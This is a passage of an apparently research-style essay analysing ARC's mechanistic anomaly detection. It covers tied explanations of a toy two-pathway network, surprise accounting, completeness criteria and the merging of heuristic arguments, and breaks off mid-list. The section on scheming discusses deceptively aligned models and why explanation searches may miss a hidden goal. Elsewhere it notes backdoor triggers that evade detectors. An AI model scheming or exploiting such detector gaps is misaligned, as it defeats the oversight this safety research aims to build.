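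The lower the explained loss, the tighter the bound. In the two-pathway network the explained loss was 0, which forced every training estimate to 0. The image classifier from earlier had an explained loss of 0.10, so its bound is 40%. Even an explanation that matched its true loss of 0.05 would leave a bound of 20%. A language model's average loss stays well above zero because text is partly unpredictable, so the bound might be useless at any sensible threshold.

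It's also unclear whether a good estimator would satisfy both assumptions. Christiano and colleagues want G to be linear, but they found that combining estimates by linear regression can give a negative answer for a quantity that cannot be negative. Neyman explains that this can happen because regression minimises squared error, so if the true value is 0.1, an estimate of −0.2 is no worse than one of 0.4.

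The guarantee fails if estimates can be negative. Suppose G's estimates from one explanation are 0.6 for 500 of the images and −0.58 for the other 500, and another explanation swaps these values between the two groups. Both explained losses are 0.01, but the two detectors disagree about every image.

Requiring sensible estimates might make G impractical. Neyman proves that no fast algorithm for estimating how often circuits accept can be linear, respect proofs and also keep every estimate between 0 and 1, unless the complexity classes P and PP are the same, which would be a great surprise. The proof gives the algorithm some easily proved facts about logical formulas, namely the average rate at which inputs satisfy formulas of a certain shape, and the fact that an input fails if it breaks any one clause. Estimates can't be negative, so the algorithm has to return exactly 0 for every input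 that fails. They also can't exceed 1, so it can reach the correct average only by returning exactly 1 for every input that succeeds. It could then count the solutions of any such formula, which computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can do.

The disagreement bound assumes that estimates stay above 0, but not that they stay below 1, so this theorem doesn't rule out the bound's assumptions. But the theorem is a warning that reasonable requirements on G can conflict.

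### Inputs outside the training set

The bound gives no guarantee about x\*, because the estimate for x\* is not part of the training average. In the two-pathway network, the bound on disagreement is 0%, yet the detectors disagree about x\*.

Some of the guarantee carries over if new inputs resemble the old ones. The bound limits how often two detectors disagree on inputs drawn from the distribution D. If no input is more than k times as likely in deployment as it is under D, the detectors disagree at most k times as often in deployment. With k = 5, the 4% limit becomes 20%, and with k = 25 it becomes 100%, so the bound no longer rules anything out. No finite k exists for an input that never occurs under D. A theft is such an input, because the vault's owners deliberately kept tampering out of their training data.

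Even within D, 4% is large compared with how often rare events occur. If one input in a million contains a backdoor trigger, the detectors could disagree about all of these inputs, which make up only 0.0001% of D.

More data can break a tie, but only if it includes inputs on which one pathway fires without the other. If pathway 1 fired without pathway 2 on 10% of the training inputs, G's estimate from Π₂ would be 0.9 on each of them, which would raise the explained loss from 0 to 0.09 for Π₂ and leave it at 0 for Π₁. The vault's owners could collect such data without staging a theft, by filming while someone stands in front of the diamond. But they would have to suspect that the network was relying on the current footage. If they included thefts in the training data instead, the tie would break in favour of Π₂, the explanation that lets thefts pass.

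### Measuring disagreement

These examples show that opposite verdicts are possible, but not how common they would be. Two existing measures of disagreement between competing models could help estimate this. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) compares a baseline classifier with every other classifier of the same type whose error rate on the training data is at most ε higher. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if one of these competitors replaced the baseline. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competitor makes a different prediction from the baseline.

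The smallest example from Marx and colleagues has 100 points arranged in an XOR pattern, which no straight line can separate. Four linear classifiers each get 75 points right. Any two differ on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. But for every point, at least one competitor disagrees with the baseline, so ambiguity is 100%. They also used ProPublica's COMPAS dataset to predict whether people would reoffend. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one made different predictions for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected predictions for 44%.

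The same measures can apply to detectors if tied explanations replace the competing classifiers and verdicts replace predictions. The verdict disagreement between two detectors is the share of inputs in a stated set S that one flags and the other passes. Discrepancy is the highest verdict disagreement between the detector in use and any detector based on a tied explanation. Ambiguity is the share of inputs in S on which at least one of those other detectors disagrees with the detector in use.

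A larger version of the two-pathway network shows how much discrepancy and ambiguity can differ. It has seven pathways that all fire on every training input, and seven explanations that each describe one pathway. S contains 100 inputs. All seven pathways fire on 30 of them, and each pathway fires alone on ten others. The detector based on Π₁ passes the 30 inputs and the ten on which pathway 1 fires alone. It flags the other 60, for which G's estimate is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Replacing Π₁ with Π₂ changes the verdict on 20 inputs, the ten where only pathway 1 fires and the ten where only pathway 2 does. Every other rival also changes 20 verdicts, so discrepancy is 20%. But each of the 70 inputs with a single active pathway gets a different verdict under at least one rival, so ambiguity is 70%.

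Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy on the training data is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. This holds for much the same reason as the bound of 2δ/t, since with only two possible labels, two classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong. But this kind of bound does not limit ambiguity. If detectors based on 50 tied explanations each flagged a different 2% of the training set, any two would disagree about only 4% of it, but every training input would be flagged by one detector and not by the other 49.

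Marx and colleagues can calculate both measures exactly for linear classifiers. They warn that counting conflicts among a sample of models may understate the problem, because the sample won't include every competing model. Nobody can list all the tied explanations of a large network, so a study that compared a few of them would give only a lower bound on ambiguity.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends these measures to models that output risk scores. The dataset with the worst discrepancy was not the one with the worst ambiguity, which is a reason to report both. The results also varied considerably with the performance metric used to define the competing models. How much equally good explanations disagree might therefore depend on whether they are scored by explained loss or by the loss recovered in causal scrubbing.

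The same paper found that conflicts could be concentrated in one group. When models predicted the risk of rearrest, ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. An overall disagreement rate for detectors could hide a similar concentration. If 99% of S consists of ordinary inputs that every detector passes, verdict disagreement can't exceed 1%, even if the detectors disagree about every anomaly. A useful test would include known anomalies and report disagreement about them separately.

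### When verdicts must agree

Two detectors with the same threshold must agree about x\* if the gap between their estimates is smaller than the distance from either estimate to the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, estimates of 0.10 and 0.15 both lead to a pass. Estimates of 0.48 and 0.52 are even closer together but lead to different verdicts.

Proofs can also force agreement, because G must be consistent with them. If Π₁ and Π₂ both include a proof that the loss on x\* is below the threshold, neither detector flags x\*. In the two-pathway network, a proof that the pathways always fire on the same inputs would make the detectors agree everywhere, if G could use it to infer what the unexplained pathway does. No such proof exists, because only one of the pathways fires on x\*.

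Detectors also agree if both explanations cover every mechanism that affects the loss on x\*. But if the explanations describe both pathways, G's estimates are exact on every input, so these detectors would never flag anything, just as if G had measured the loss directly. ARC's proposal can work only if Π leaves out the mechanisms that weren't responsible for the low training loss. When either pathway alone would have been enough to make the training loss low, it is unclear which of them, if either, Π should leave out.

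Even explanations that differ only in irrelevant details can disagree, depending on G. Neyman constructs a fast algorithm that is linear and respects proofs. It treats the proofs as constraints on a list of estimates and returns some list that satisfies them all. He describes its estimates as "in some sense arbitrary", because many other lists would usually satisfy the same constraints.

A variant of the algorithm returns the centre of the range of permitted lists, but irrelevant information can change its answer. Given no information about three circuits, it estimates that each accepts half of its inputs. Neyman then adds a fourth circuit that accepts only when the other three all do, along with constraints that would hold whatever the three circuits were. These additions contain no information about the original circuits, but the estimate for each rises from 0.50 to 0.56. If these were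 estimated losses and the threshold were 0.55, an input that had passed would now be flagged. An ideal G would ignore irrelevant arguments, but Neyman thinks it would be difficult to define "irrelevant" formally.

### Perfect knowledge of the inputs

Research on ordinary anomaly detection gives some reason to doubt that detectors disagree only because they have too little information about which inputs are normal. A common method models the density of the training distribution, which is high where examples are crowded together and low where they are sparse, and flags inputs with low density. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) considers what would happen if this model were exactly right.

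There are infinitely many ways to divide a distribution into a normal 95% and an anomalous 5%. For a bell curve, the anomalous part could be both tails, one tail or a narrow strip down the middle. Explained loss leaves a similar freedom because it fixes the average of G's estimates but not the individual estimates.

Looking for low density narrows the choice, but an input's density depends on how it is described. Suppose a collection contains squares whose sides are equally likely to be any length between 0 and 1 metre. If the detector works with side lengths, every square has the same density. If it works with areas, a square with side s has a density of 1/(2s), which is 5 for a side of 0.1 and about 0.56 for a side of 0.9. Large squares then look more anomalous than small ones, although the collection is the same.

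Le Lan and Dinh prove much stronger versions of this. For continuous inputs, a suitable reversible change in how the inputs are described can produce almost any ranking from normal to anomalous. If the inputs have at least two dimensions, such a change can swap the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. In one of their examples, a few white pixels stand out against many nearly black ones. A perfect density model gives both groups the same density, because the nearly black pixels are spread over a range of colours 1,000 times larger, and it gives the lowest density to pixels of a particular dark grey.

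The comparison with mechanistic anomaly detection is imperfect because describing x\* differently doesn't change the network's loss on it, and ARC's detector would work from the network's weights, not from how common x\* is. Le Lan and Dinh's proofs also need continuous inputs with a positive density everywhere, so they don't apply directly to text. Arbitrary choices about how to divide text into units cause a similar problem, though. More data can still help choose between explanations. In the vault example, filming with the diamond hidden would show which explanation is right.

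Le Lan and Dinh recommend making assumptions about anomalies explicit. One way is to take the ratio of an input's density under the distribution of normal inputs to its density under a second distribution that represents a guess about anomalies. This ratio doesn't depend on how one describes the input, but somebody has to supply the guess. Choosing between Π₁ and Π₂ in the two-pathway network similarly requires a reason that the training loss doesn't provide.

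## Criteria for preferring one explanation

One way to break a tie between explanations is to add a criterion, such as simplicity. The two-pathway network is a good test of any such criterion because the right choice of explanation is clear in both versions. In the vault version, only Π₁, which describes the pathway that tracks the real diamond, leads the detector to flag the theft x\*. In the aeroplane version, the detector should pass an image even if the wings or the tail are out of frame, so the best explanation is the union of Π₁ and Π₂.

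### Counting surprise in bits

Jacob Hilton proposed surprise accounting, a way of scoring explanations, in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and ten heads in a row carry 10. The score for an explanation is:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

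One criterion for comparing explanations is the sum of two terms, where a lower total is better. The first term counts how often the explanation "just worked out" for no apparent reason, or equivalently how many free choices it contains. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew the explanation.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output is like a coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits. But the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying that this gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit and reduces the surprise of each output to about 0.415 bits.

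The circuit also has two halves that read the same inputs, and the NOT gates in one half follow a pattern set by those in the other. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair of corresponding positions, and raises the estimated chance of TRUE to 78.125%. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Describing this takes another 7 bits and completes the explanation. Each half always outputs the opposite of the other, so one of them is always TRUE.

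| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| OR gate and NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| OR gate and both patterns | 23 | 0 | 23 |

This score penalises explanations that merely list the network's behaviour. A lookup table of every training example leaves no surprise in the behaviour, but each entry adds to the score. ARC would accept a lookup table only if no other explanation had a lower score, which could happen with a network that had memorised unrelated facts.

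Suppose the two-pathway network has 1,000 training inputs and either pathway takes 40 bits to describe. With no explanation, G gives the network a 19% chance of outputting 1 on each input, so 1,000 such outputs carry about 2,396 bits of surprise.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) | Verdict on x\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,396 | 2,396 | flag |
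| Π₁ | 40 | 0 | 40 | flag |
| Π₂ | 40 | 0 | 40 | pass |
| Π₁ and Π₂ | 80 | 0 | 80 | pass |

Π₁ and Π₂ still tie on total surprise. Their union requires 40 more bits than either and explains no more of the training loss, so minimising total surprise means leaving out one of the pathways. The choice of which to leave out is arbitrary, and therefore so is whether x\* is flagged as anomalous. ARC hopes to find explanations by using gradient descent to minimise total surprise, and in this case the result could depend on where the search starts.

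A slight difference in description length would break the tie, but perhaps in favour of the wrong explanation, since recognising the image of a diamond is presumably simpler than keeping track of a real one. If pathway 2 took only 30 bits to describe, Π₂ would have the lowest total and the detector would not flag the theft.

Surprise accounting favors an explanation with both pathways if each is needed often enough in training. Suppose pathway 1 doesn't fire on n of the 1,000 inputs, and pathway 2 doesn't fire on n others. Π₁ alone then leaves log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, of surprise on each of the n inputs where only pathway 2 fires. Describing pathway 2 as well takes another 40 bits, which is worthwhile once n reaches 13.

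Surprise adds up over the training set instead of being averaged, so with enough data, even a mechanism that matters on one input in a million can save more bits than it takes to describe. This is an advantage over explained loss, but it doesn't help with a mechanism that is redundant on every training input, because describing it saves no bits however large the training set is.

### Cherry-picked arguments

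An explanation can also make G's estimate less accurate by being selective, even if every argument in it is correct. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which introduced heuristic estimators, discusses this problem. Suppose a sum has 100 terms, of which 60 are +1 and 40 are −1, so the total is 20. With no arguments, G estimates 0 for each term and 0 for the total. Given correct calculations of only the 40 negative terms, it estimates −40, which is three times as far from the truth. Proofs don't have this weakness, but selectively chosen heuristic arguments can make an estimate arbitrarily bad, and the paper shows that various simple fixes fail.

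Christiano and colleagues leave open whether G should be responsible for noticing such a selection. They don't expect surprise accounting to stop cherry-picked arguments from fooling G, but they think it would help in the search for better arguments. If each calculated term in the example counts as 1 bit and the other terms are treated as coin flips, the selective argument uses 40 bits. The total can then be 20 only if all 60 remaining terms are +1, which adds 60 bits of surprise. With no argument, the only surprise is that of getting exactly 60 heads in 100 coin flips, about 6.5 bits, so surprise accounting rates the selective argument as much worse than no argument.

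But that comparison requires knowing that the true total is 20. The equivalent for a network is its average training loss, which anyone can measure. ARC would also like G to estimate the probability of a catastrophe too rare to appear in any sample, and that estimate can't be checked this way.

Cherry-picking can happen without an adversary, because a search that adjusts Π until the explained loss is low selects arguments for their effect on the estimate. Π₁ and Π₂ are also selective, though more mildly, since each leaves out a working pathway. This omission doesn't show up as surprise because it doesn't distort the estimate of the training loss.

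### Dependence on the description language

Surprise accounting resembles the minimum description length principle, which prefers the hypothesis that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the length of the hypothesis itself. Unlike that principle, surprise accounting tries to explain why a particular circuit or network produces the data. If the data are the 256 outputs of ARC's circuit, the shortest description is a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, which doesn't explain why the original circuit behaves as it does. For the two-pathway network, the equivalent hypothesis is "the output is always 1", and a detector based on it would never flag anything. To be useful for anomaly detection, a description-length criterion has to compare arguments about the network's actual weights.

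The number of bits also depends on which alternatives are considered. Specifying the OR gate took 1 bit because ARC considered only AND and OR gates. With four equally likely types of gate, it would have taken 2. Such choices can change how explanations rank. In ARC's example, adding the NOT pattern improves the total by only 0.08 bits, assuming that a pair of corresponding positions is equally likely to match or differ. If the assumed chance of a match were 55%, describing the pattern (7 matches and 8 differences) would take about 15.25 bits instead of 15, and the explanation without it would rank higher. Choosing the alternatives in a principled way remains an open problem.

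Kolmogorov complexity might seem less arbitrary. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This still depends on the programming language, but a standard result called the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every string x:

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The constant c is roughly the length of a program that lets one language run programs written in the other. It is the same for all strings, so it adds little to a very long description. But in a comparison of two strings, changing the language can lengthen one description by up to c and shorten the other by up to c, which can reverse any gap smaller than 2c.

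For example, let c be 1,000 bits, and suppose that in language A the shortest description of Π₁ is 50,000 bits and that of Π₂ is 50,600. In language B they could be 50,900 and 49,700. The explanation in terms of a real diamond would presumably be shorter in a language with built-in terms for solid objects, and the explanation in terms of its image would be shorter in one with built-in terms for patterns of pixels. The theorem doesn't determine which language to use, so it can't settle which explanation is simpler when the lengths are this close.

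No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A practical criterion would have to use a substitute, such as the length of the shortest program that finishes within a time limit, and the choice of limit could affect the ranking.

### Completeness

Completeness pulls in the opposite direction from compression because it requires an explanation to include backup mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, review a definition that researchers use for circuits. Let M be the whole network, C a circuit within it, and F a measure of performance. The circuit is complete if, for every set K of its parts, removing K has about the same effect on the circuit as on the network:

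|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small

Let F be the average output of the two-pathway network on its training inputs, and let the circuit C contain only pathway 1. If we remove pathway 1 from both the network and C, C has nothing left and outputs 0, but the network still has pathway 2 and outputs 1. This difference is the largest possible, so Π₁ is incomplete. Π₂ is incomplete for the same reason. Their union is complete because it contains everything in the network.

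A related requirement, minimality, is meant to exclude unnecessary parts. It allows a part if removing it makes a large difference in at least one situation, even one where other parts are already missing. Pathway 2 passes this test because removing it after pathway 1 changes the output from 1 to 0. The union is therefore both complete and minimal, although surprise accounting counts half of it as waste. Surprise accounting depends only on the intact network's behavior on its training data, where the second pathway makes no difference, while completeness and minimality also depend on how damaged versions of the network behave.

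Completeness therefore does settle the verdict, since x\* passes when the explanation is the union. Passing is the right verdict for the aeroplane without visible wings but the wrong one for the theft. A complete explanation includes pathway 2 because that pathway could have kept the training loss low on its own, whether or not the owners would approve of how it works.

Testing completeness exactly is also impractical for large circuits, because a circuit with just 30 parts has more than a billion subsets to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that search algorithms usually satisfy these criteria only approximately, and that completeness and minimality can conflict with each other or with the need for a circuit to reproduce the network's behaviour.

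### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi aim more broadly to give researchers good reasons for choosing between explanations. They cite two research teams whose explanations of the same model on the same task both seemed valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms. Their framework takes virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science and defines most of them mathematically. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between explanations.

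Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities in an explanation, its description length and its Kolmogorov complexity. These can disagree, since one elaborate component counts as fewer entities than three simple ones but may take longer to describe. The choice of measure has mattered in practice for sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging the resulting explanations by description length instead of the number of active features solved several problems, including non-uniqueness. This result is encouraging but concerns only the choice between lists of features produced by one method. They still regard the right definition of simplicity for interpretability as an open question.

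An explanation is hard to vary if small changes make it worse. Formally, it is at a local maximum of:

log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here means the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. Both Π₁ and Π₂ should meet this condition. Removing a necessary detail from either would lower its accuracy, and adding a further detail would increase its complexity without improving its accuracy, which is already perfect. Moving from Π₁ to Π₂ would require replacing the whole explanation, so each can be at its own local maximum.

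Co-explanation, another virtue, measures how much better an explanation accounts for the data together than one item at a time. It is the log probability of all the data minus the sum of the log probabilities of the individual items. Π₁ and Π₂ give every training output a probability of 1, so both score 0.

Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation gives to data nobody had seen when it was devised. The network outputs 1 on x\*. Π₂ gives this output a probability of 1 and Π₁ gives it 0.1, so fruitfulness favours Π₂, the explanation that fails to flag the theft. An anomaly detector needs an explanation that does not predict the network's success on anomalies, whereas in most sciences it makes sense to prefer the theory that predicts new observations.

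Ayonrinde and Jaburi value these properties as signs that an explanation is likely to be true. The properties could therefore help in choosing between the two incompatible explanations that motivated the framework, since at least one of those must be wrong. But Π₁ and Π₂ are both true, so evidence of truth is no reason to prefer one over the other.

In their companion paper on the philosophy of mechanistic interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation also depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals. They conclude that no general method can find explanations that are best for every purpose. In the two-pathway network, for example, the vault's owners want a detector that catches thefts. That goal gives them a good reason to choose Π₁, but they can act on it only if they already know which pathway tracks the diamond.

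### Selection by training history

The criteria so far apply to the finished network. ARC now hopes to use the network's training history as well. In ARC's 2026 overview, Winer describes a plan to monitor training, record structure as training adds it to the weights, and give that record to the estimator as advice.

Cryptography gives one reason to use a record of training when choosing an explanation. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, an efficient observer would learn nothing more by studying the finished network, but a record made during training might still contain the hidden information.

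Winer uses AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without a training set, to illustrate what such a record might look like. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines everything about the network. But recovering the weights from that program requires running the training again. A longer program could produce them in less time, and a still longer one in even less. Winer suggests that the advice might consist of the whole series, from short, slow programs to long, fast ones. He also draws on sophistication, which measures only the structured part of a description and not its random detail. He admits that many of these ideas are not fully thought through.

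If the record includes all the structure that training added, it will include both pathways. A criterion based on the record would then select the union of the two, as completeness does, and the detector would not flag x\*.

In its work on surprise accounting, ARC recommends comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Suppose a trained network contains two pathways, either of which is enough for low loss, and a random network would have a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of containing each. Drawing random networks until one had low loss would almost certainly produce a network with only one pathway. Finding both suggests that training did more than the low loss required, perhaps because gradient descent strengthened both pathways at once. A 40-bit explanation, which covers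 only one pathway, would then leave out half of what training built, and the training record could reveal this.

Another possible criterion is to credit only the structure that originally lowered the loss during training. Suppose pathway 2 forms first and lowers the loss to 0, and pathway 1 forms later because a different task requires it. By this rule, Π₂ is the explanation and the detector does not flag the theft. If the pathways had formed in the opposite order, Π₁ would be the explanation and the detector would flag the theft. Training history can decide between the explanations in such cases, but the pathway the owners would prefer may not form first. The network might well learn a simple image detector faster than a representation of a real diamond.

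Under this rule, two networks with identical weights could also receive different verdicts on the same input because their pathways formed in a different order. Christiano's original notion of a mechanistic explanation concerns how the weights produce the output, which is the same in both networks. The different verdicts might be acceptable if "the reason for low loss" instead means the reason training produced these weights.

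### Leaving room for scheming

Any search for explanations also has limited compute, so it can't explain everything and needs a score that directs it to what matters. ARC hopes to keep the search to a practical fraction of the compute used for training. A researcher who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 doubts that a suitable score exists.

His objection starts with facts that a network simply absorbs from its data. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the words often appear together, and the explanation should take this as given. But it must not take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, because that would also be true of a scheming, or deceptively aligned, model. In that case, the explanation would need to break the good behaviour down into the model's hidden goal and its belief that behaving well would serve that goal.

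Rewarding deeper explanations would cause a different problem. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A search rewarded for connecting these facts could use up its whole budget working out Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use. Explaining scheming adds nothing to the account of the model's performance and doesn't make it simpler, so the score has to lead the search to explain scheming without also leading it to explain everything else that adds nothing.

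Surprise accounting illustrates the difficulty. Once the explanation "the model behaves well when asked to" has removed all the surprise from the training behaviour, describing a hidden motive, like describing the second pathway, adds bits to the explanation without removing any more surprise.

One reply from the ARC side is that training already solves a similar problem. Gradient descent somehow leads a network to memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack" while compressing many facts about falling fruit into a more general form. A score for explanations might make the same trade-offs if it closely paralleled training, and would take as given only what the network takes as given. A scheming model infers from its other goals and beliefs that it should behave well, so the explanation would have to include that reasoning. The former ARC researcher was not persuaded. He thinks of training roughly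 as a preference for simplicity combined with evidence from data, which explains why networks learn useful things but doesn't rule out scheming. The score would have to allocate effort as well as training does and also reliably uncover the scheming.

The reply is plausible if the score can track what the network computes, because scheming would be part of that computation. Recording structure during training might make this possible. Winer says the record should gain each new fact as the model learns it, including any fact that a harmful plan relies on. But this makes the record more like a complete explanation, which also covers mechanisms that the detector is supposed to flag.

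Another ARC researcher made a more modest defence, arguing that a formal framework for heuristic arguments would probably be useful even if the larger plan changed, provided ARC could convincingly apply it to neural networks. At first he thought this goal might avoid the problem of facts absorbed from data. After discussion he conceded that no realistic application to alignment could avoid it, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. He still expected the problem to be easier to tackle once there was a working notion of explanation, but agreed that it was worth starting work on both at the same time.

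ARC has also considered starting from a definition of catastrophe. The search would use a trusted but slow checker that can tell whether an action is catastrophic, and work backwards from its output to the parts of the model that affect it. In the vault, a checker that recognised thefts should direct the search to pathway 1, which responds to whether the diamond is there. This would choose between the explanations for a reason the owners care about. But when the researcher left, ARC had no concrete plan for tracing the checker's output back through the model, and the owners would first need a checker they could trust to recognise a theft.

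## Combining explanations instead of choosing one

None of the criteria for choosing between Π₁ and Π₂ reliably catches the theft in the vault, so it might be better not to choose. One alternative is to merge the explanations by giving G all the arguments and having it produce a single estimate. Another is Christiano's worst-case rule, which considers many partial explanations and flags an input if any acceptable one fails to account for it.

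These strategies give opposite results on the two-pathway network. With both Π₁ and Π₂, G's estimates are exact, so x\* passes. The worst-case rule flags x\* because Π₁ alone accounts for all the training data but not for x\*.

| Input | Pathways that fire | Π₁ alone | Π₂ alone | Merged | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any training input | 1 and 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| x\* | 2 only | flag | pass | pass | flag |
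| y\* | 1 only | pass | flag | pass | flag |

In the vault, merging misses the theft. The worst-case rule catches it, but also raises a false alarm when a guard blocks the camera. In the aeroplane version, merging classifies both inputs correctly, while the worst-case rule gets both wrong. The two methods differ more in the network with seven pathways, where each single-pathway detector flags 60 of the 100 inputs. Merging all seven explanations flags none of the inputs, while the worst-case rule flags the 70 that at least one detector flags.

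### What a good merge would do

Merging is easy in the two-pathway network because G knows how the pathways combine. More often, G would have several arguments that each support a different estimate of the same quantity, and nothing to tell it how to reconcile them. Christiano and colleagues start from the principle that G shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. In the digit example, G estimates the sum at 90.5 after the first proof. If it could already tell that the second proof would lower this estimate, it should have lowered it. In symbols, where Π′ is a smaller set of arguments contained in Π:

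G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

However, G could satisfy this equation by detecting expressions of this form and treating them as a special case, without improving its other estimates.

Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider a test that uses true values. Take a distribution of similar problems, and let X be the estimate of Y that one argument supports. A merged estimate f is X-accurate if its error has no overall relationship with X:

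E[(Y − f) · X] = 0

Here E means the average over the distribution of problems. The condition holds exactly when adding a multiple of X to f cannot reduce the average squared error. If f meets this condition for every X in a set, f is called multiaccurate, a term from research on algorithmic fairness.

For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁. The average of this error times c₁ is 2 instead of 0, so the estimate is not c₁-accurate.

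Linear regression produces multiaccurate merges, because it finds the weights on the separate estimates that minimise the average squared error. We can try this on the two-pathway network. Let the problems be inputs on which each pathway fires independently with probability 0.1, as G assumes by default. Regressing the true loss on the two estimates and a constant gives:

merged estimate = estimate from Π₁ + estimate from Π₂ − 0.81

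The 0.81 is G's estimate with no explanation. For x\* the merged estimate is 0.9 + 0 − 0.81 = 0.09, which is a pass. But for a training input it is 0 + 0 − 0.81 = −0.81, and this loss can't be negative. Multiplying works better:

merged estimate = (estimate from Π₁ × estimate from Π₂) / 0.81

This gives the true loss on every input, including those where neither pathway fires, for which the result is 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.81 = 1. It works because the loss in this network is a product, and G would need some source for that information.

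The regression also depends on which problems we include. If we use only the training inputs, both estimates and the true loss are always 0, so any weights on Π₁ and Π₂ fit perfectly. Some of those weights ignore Π₁ and others ignore Π₂, so we still have to choose between the explanations when we choose the weights.

### Arguments that overlap

With larger sets of arguments, G must also avoid counting the same consideration twice. Christiano and colleagues study this in the problem of estimating the average product of several related quantities, each of which follows a bell curve with mean 0. For four such quantities, a standard theorem gives:

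E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃

C₁₂ is the covariance of Z₁ and Z₂, which measures how much they vary together. The sum, called the hafnian, has one term for each way of dividing the quantities into pairs, so it has 3 terms for four quantities and 654,729,075 for twenty. The problem is relevant to neural networks because the same difficulty arises when estimating the average output of any computation that multiplies quantities together.

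In an argument about the hafnian, we might calculate some of the terms and leave the rest at their default value of 0. We can cover many terms without listing them. For instance, if we split twenty quantities into five groups of four and form pairs only within groups, there are 3⁵ = 243 terms, and we can find their total by multiplying five short sums.

Suppose two arguments cover 100 terms each. If they have no terms in common, G should add their totals. If they cover the same 100 terms, it should average them, giving each a weight of ½. If they share 50 terms, regression over random covariances gives each a weight of 100/150, or ⅔. G can't compute the right weights without the number of shared terms.

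Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the shared terms is #P-hard, so a fast method for this would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any logical formula. They start with a formula made of clauses, each a condition on three true-or-false variables. They then construct one argument whose terms correspond to all the ways of setting the variables, and another whose terms correspond to the ways of satisfying each clause separately. The shared terms correspond to the settings that satisfy the whole formula. Both arguments are short, and each is easy to evaluate by itself.

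This theorem concerns only linear merges, which multiply each estimate by a weight and add the results. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no fast algorithm can find any merge, linear or not, that is accurate with respect to both arguments and its own output. An argument could include advice on how to merge it with others, but they expect G would need such advice for every pair of arguments, which means 499,500 pairs for 1,000 arguments.

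Arguments can sometimes be merged approximately. An algorithm for this draws random terms from one argument, checks what fraction the other also covers, and uses this estimate of the overlap in the regression. The number of samples it needs grows with 1/σ⁴, where σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of correlations between the arguments' estimates. For two positively correlated arguments, σ is 1 minus their correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 contributes a factor of 10,000 and one of 0.99 contributes a factor of 100 million. If two arguments cover exponentially many terms and differ in only one, the running time can be exponential too.

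Near-duplicate explanations are the hardest to merge, because using the small difference between them can require huge weights with opposite signs, which magnify any error in the estimated overlap. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, would probably remove the dependence on σ, but Christiano and colleagues believe the resulting merge might not be accurate with respect to its own output. They leave open whether a fast approximate merge exists in general.

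This is a problem for tied explanations, since many of them are probably near-duplicates, like the proof strategies of Gross and colleagues that share one interpretation of a network. Overlap might be avoidable by design. Winer reports in ARC's 2026 overview that many of its algorithms build an estimate from terms with no apparent reason to be correlated. But those algorithms construct a single explanation, and explanations from separate searches would overlap more than those terms do. There are also few explanations of trained networks to combine yet, since ARC's method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) has good guarantees only at initialisation.

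### Three estimates of a permanent

Even when merging explanations is computationally easy, it can be unclear what a good merge is. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the permanent of a square matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (4, 2) and (1, 1), the permanent is 4 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 6.

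For large matrices there are too many choices to check, but there are three natural shortcuts:

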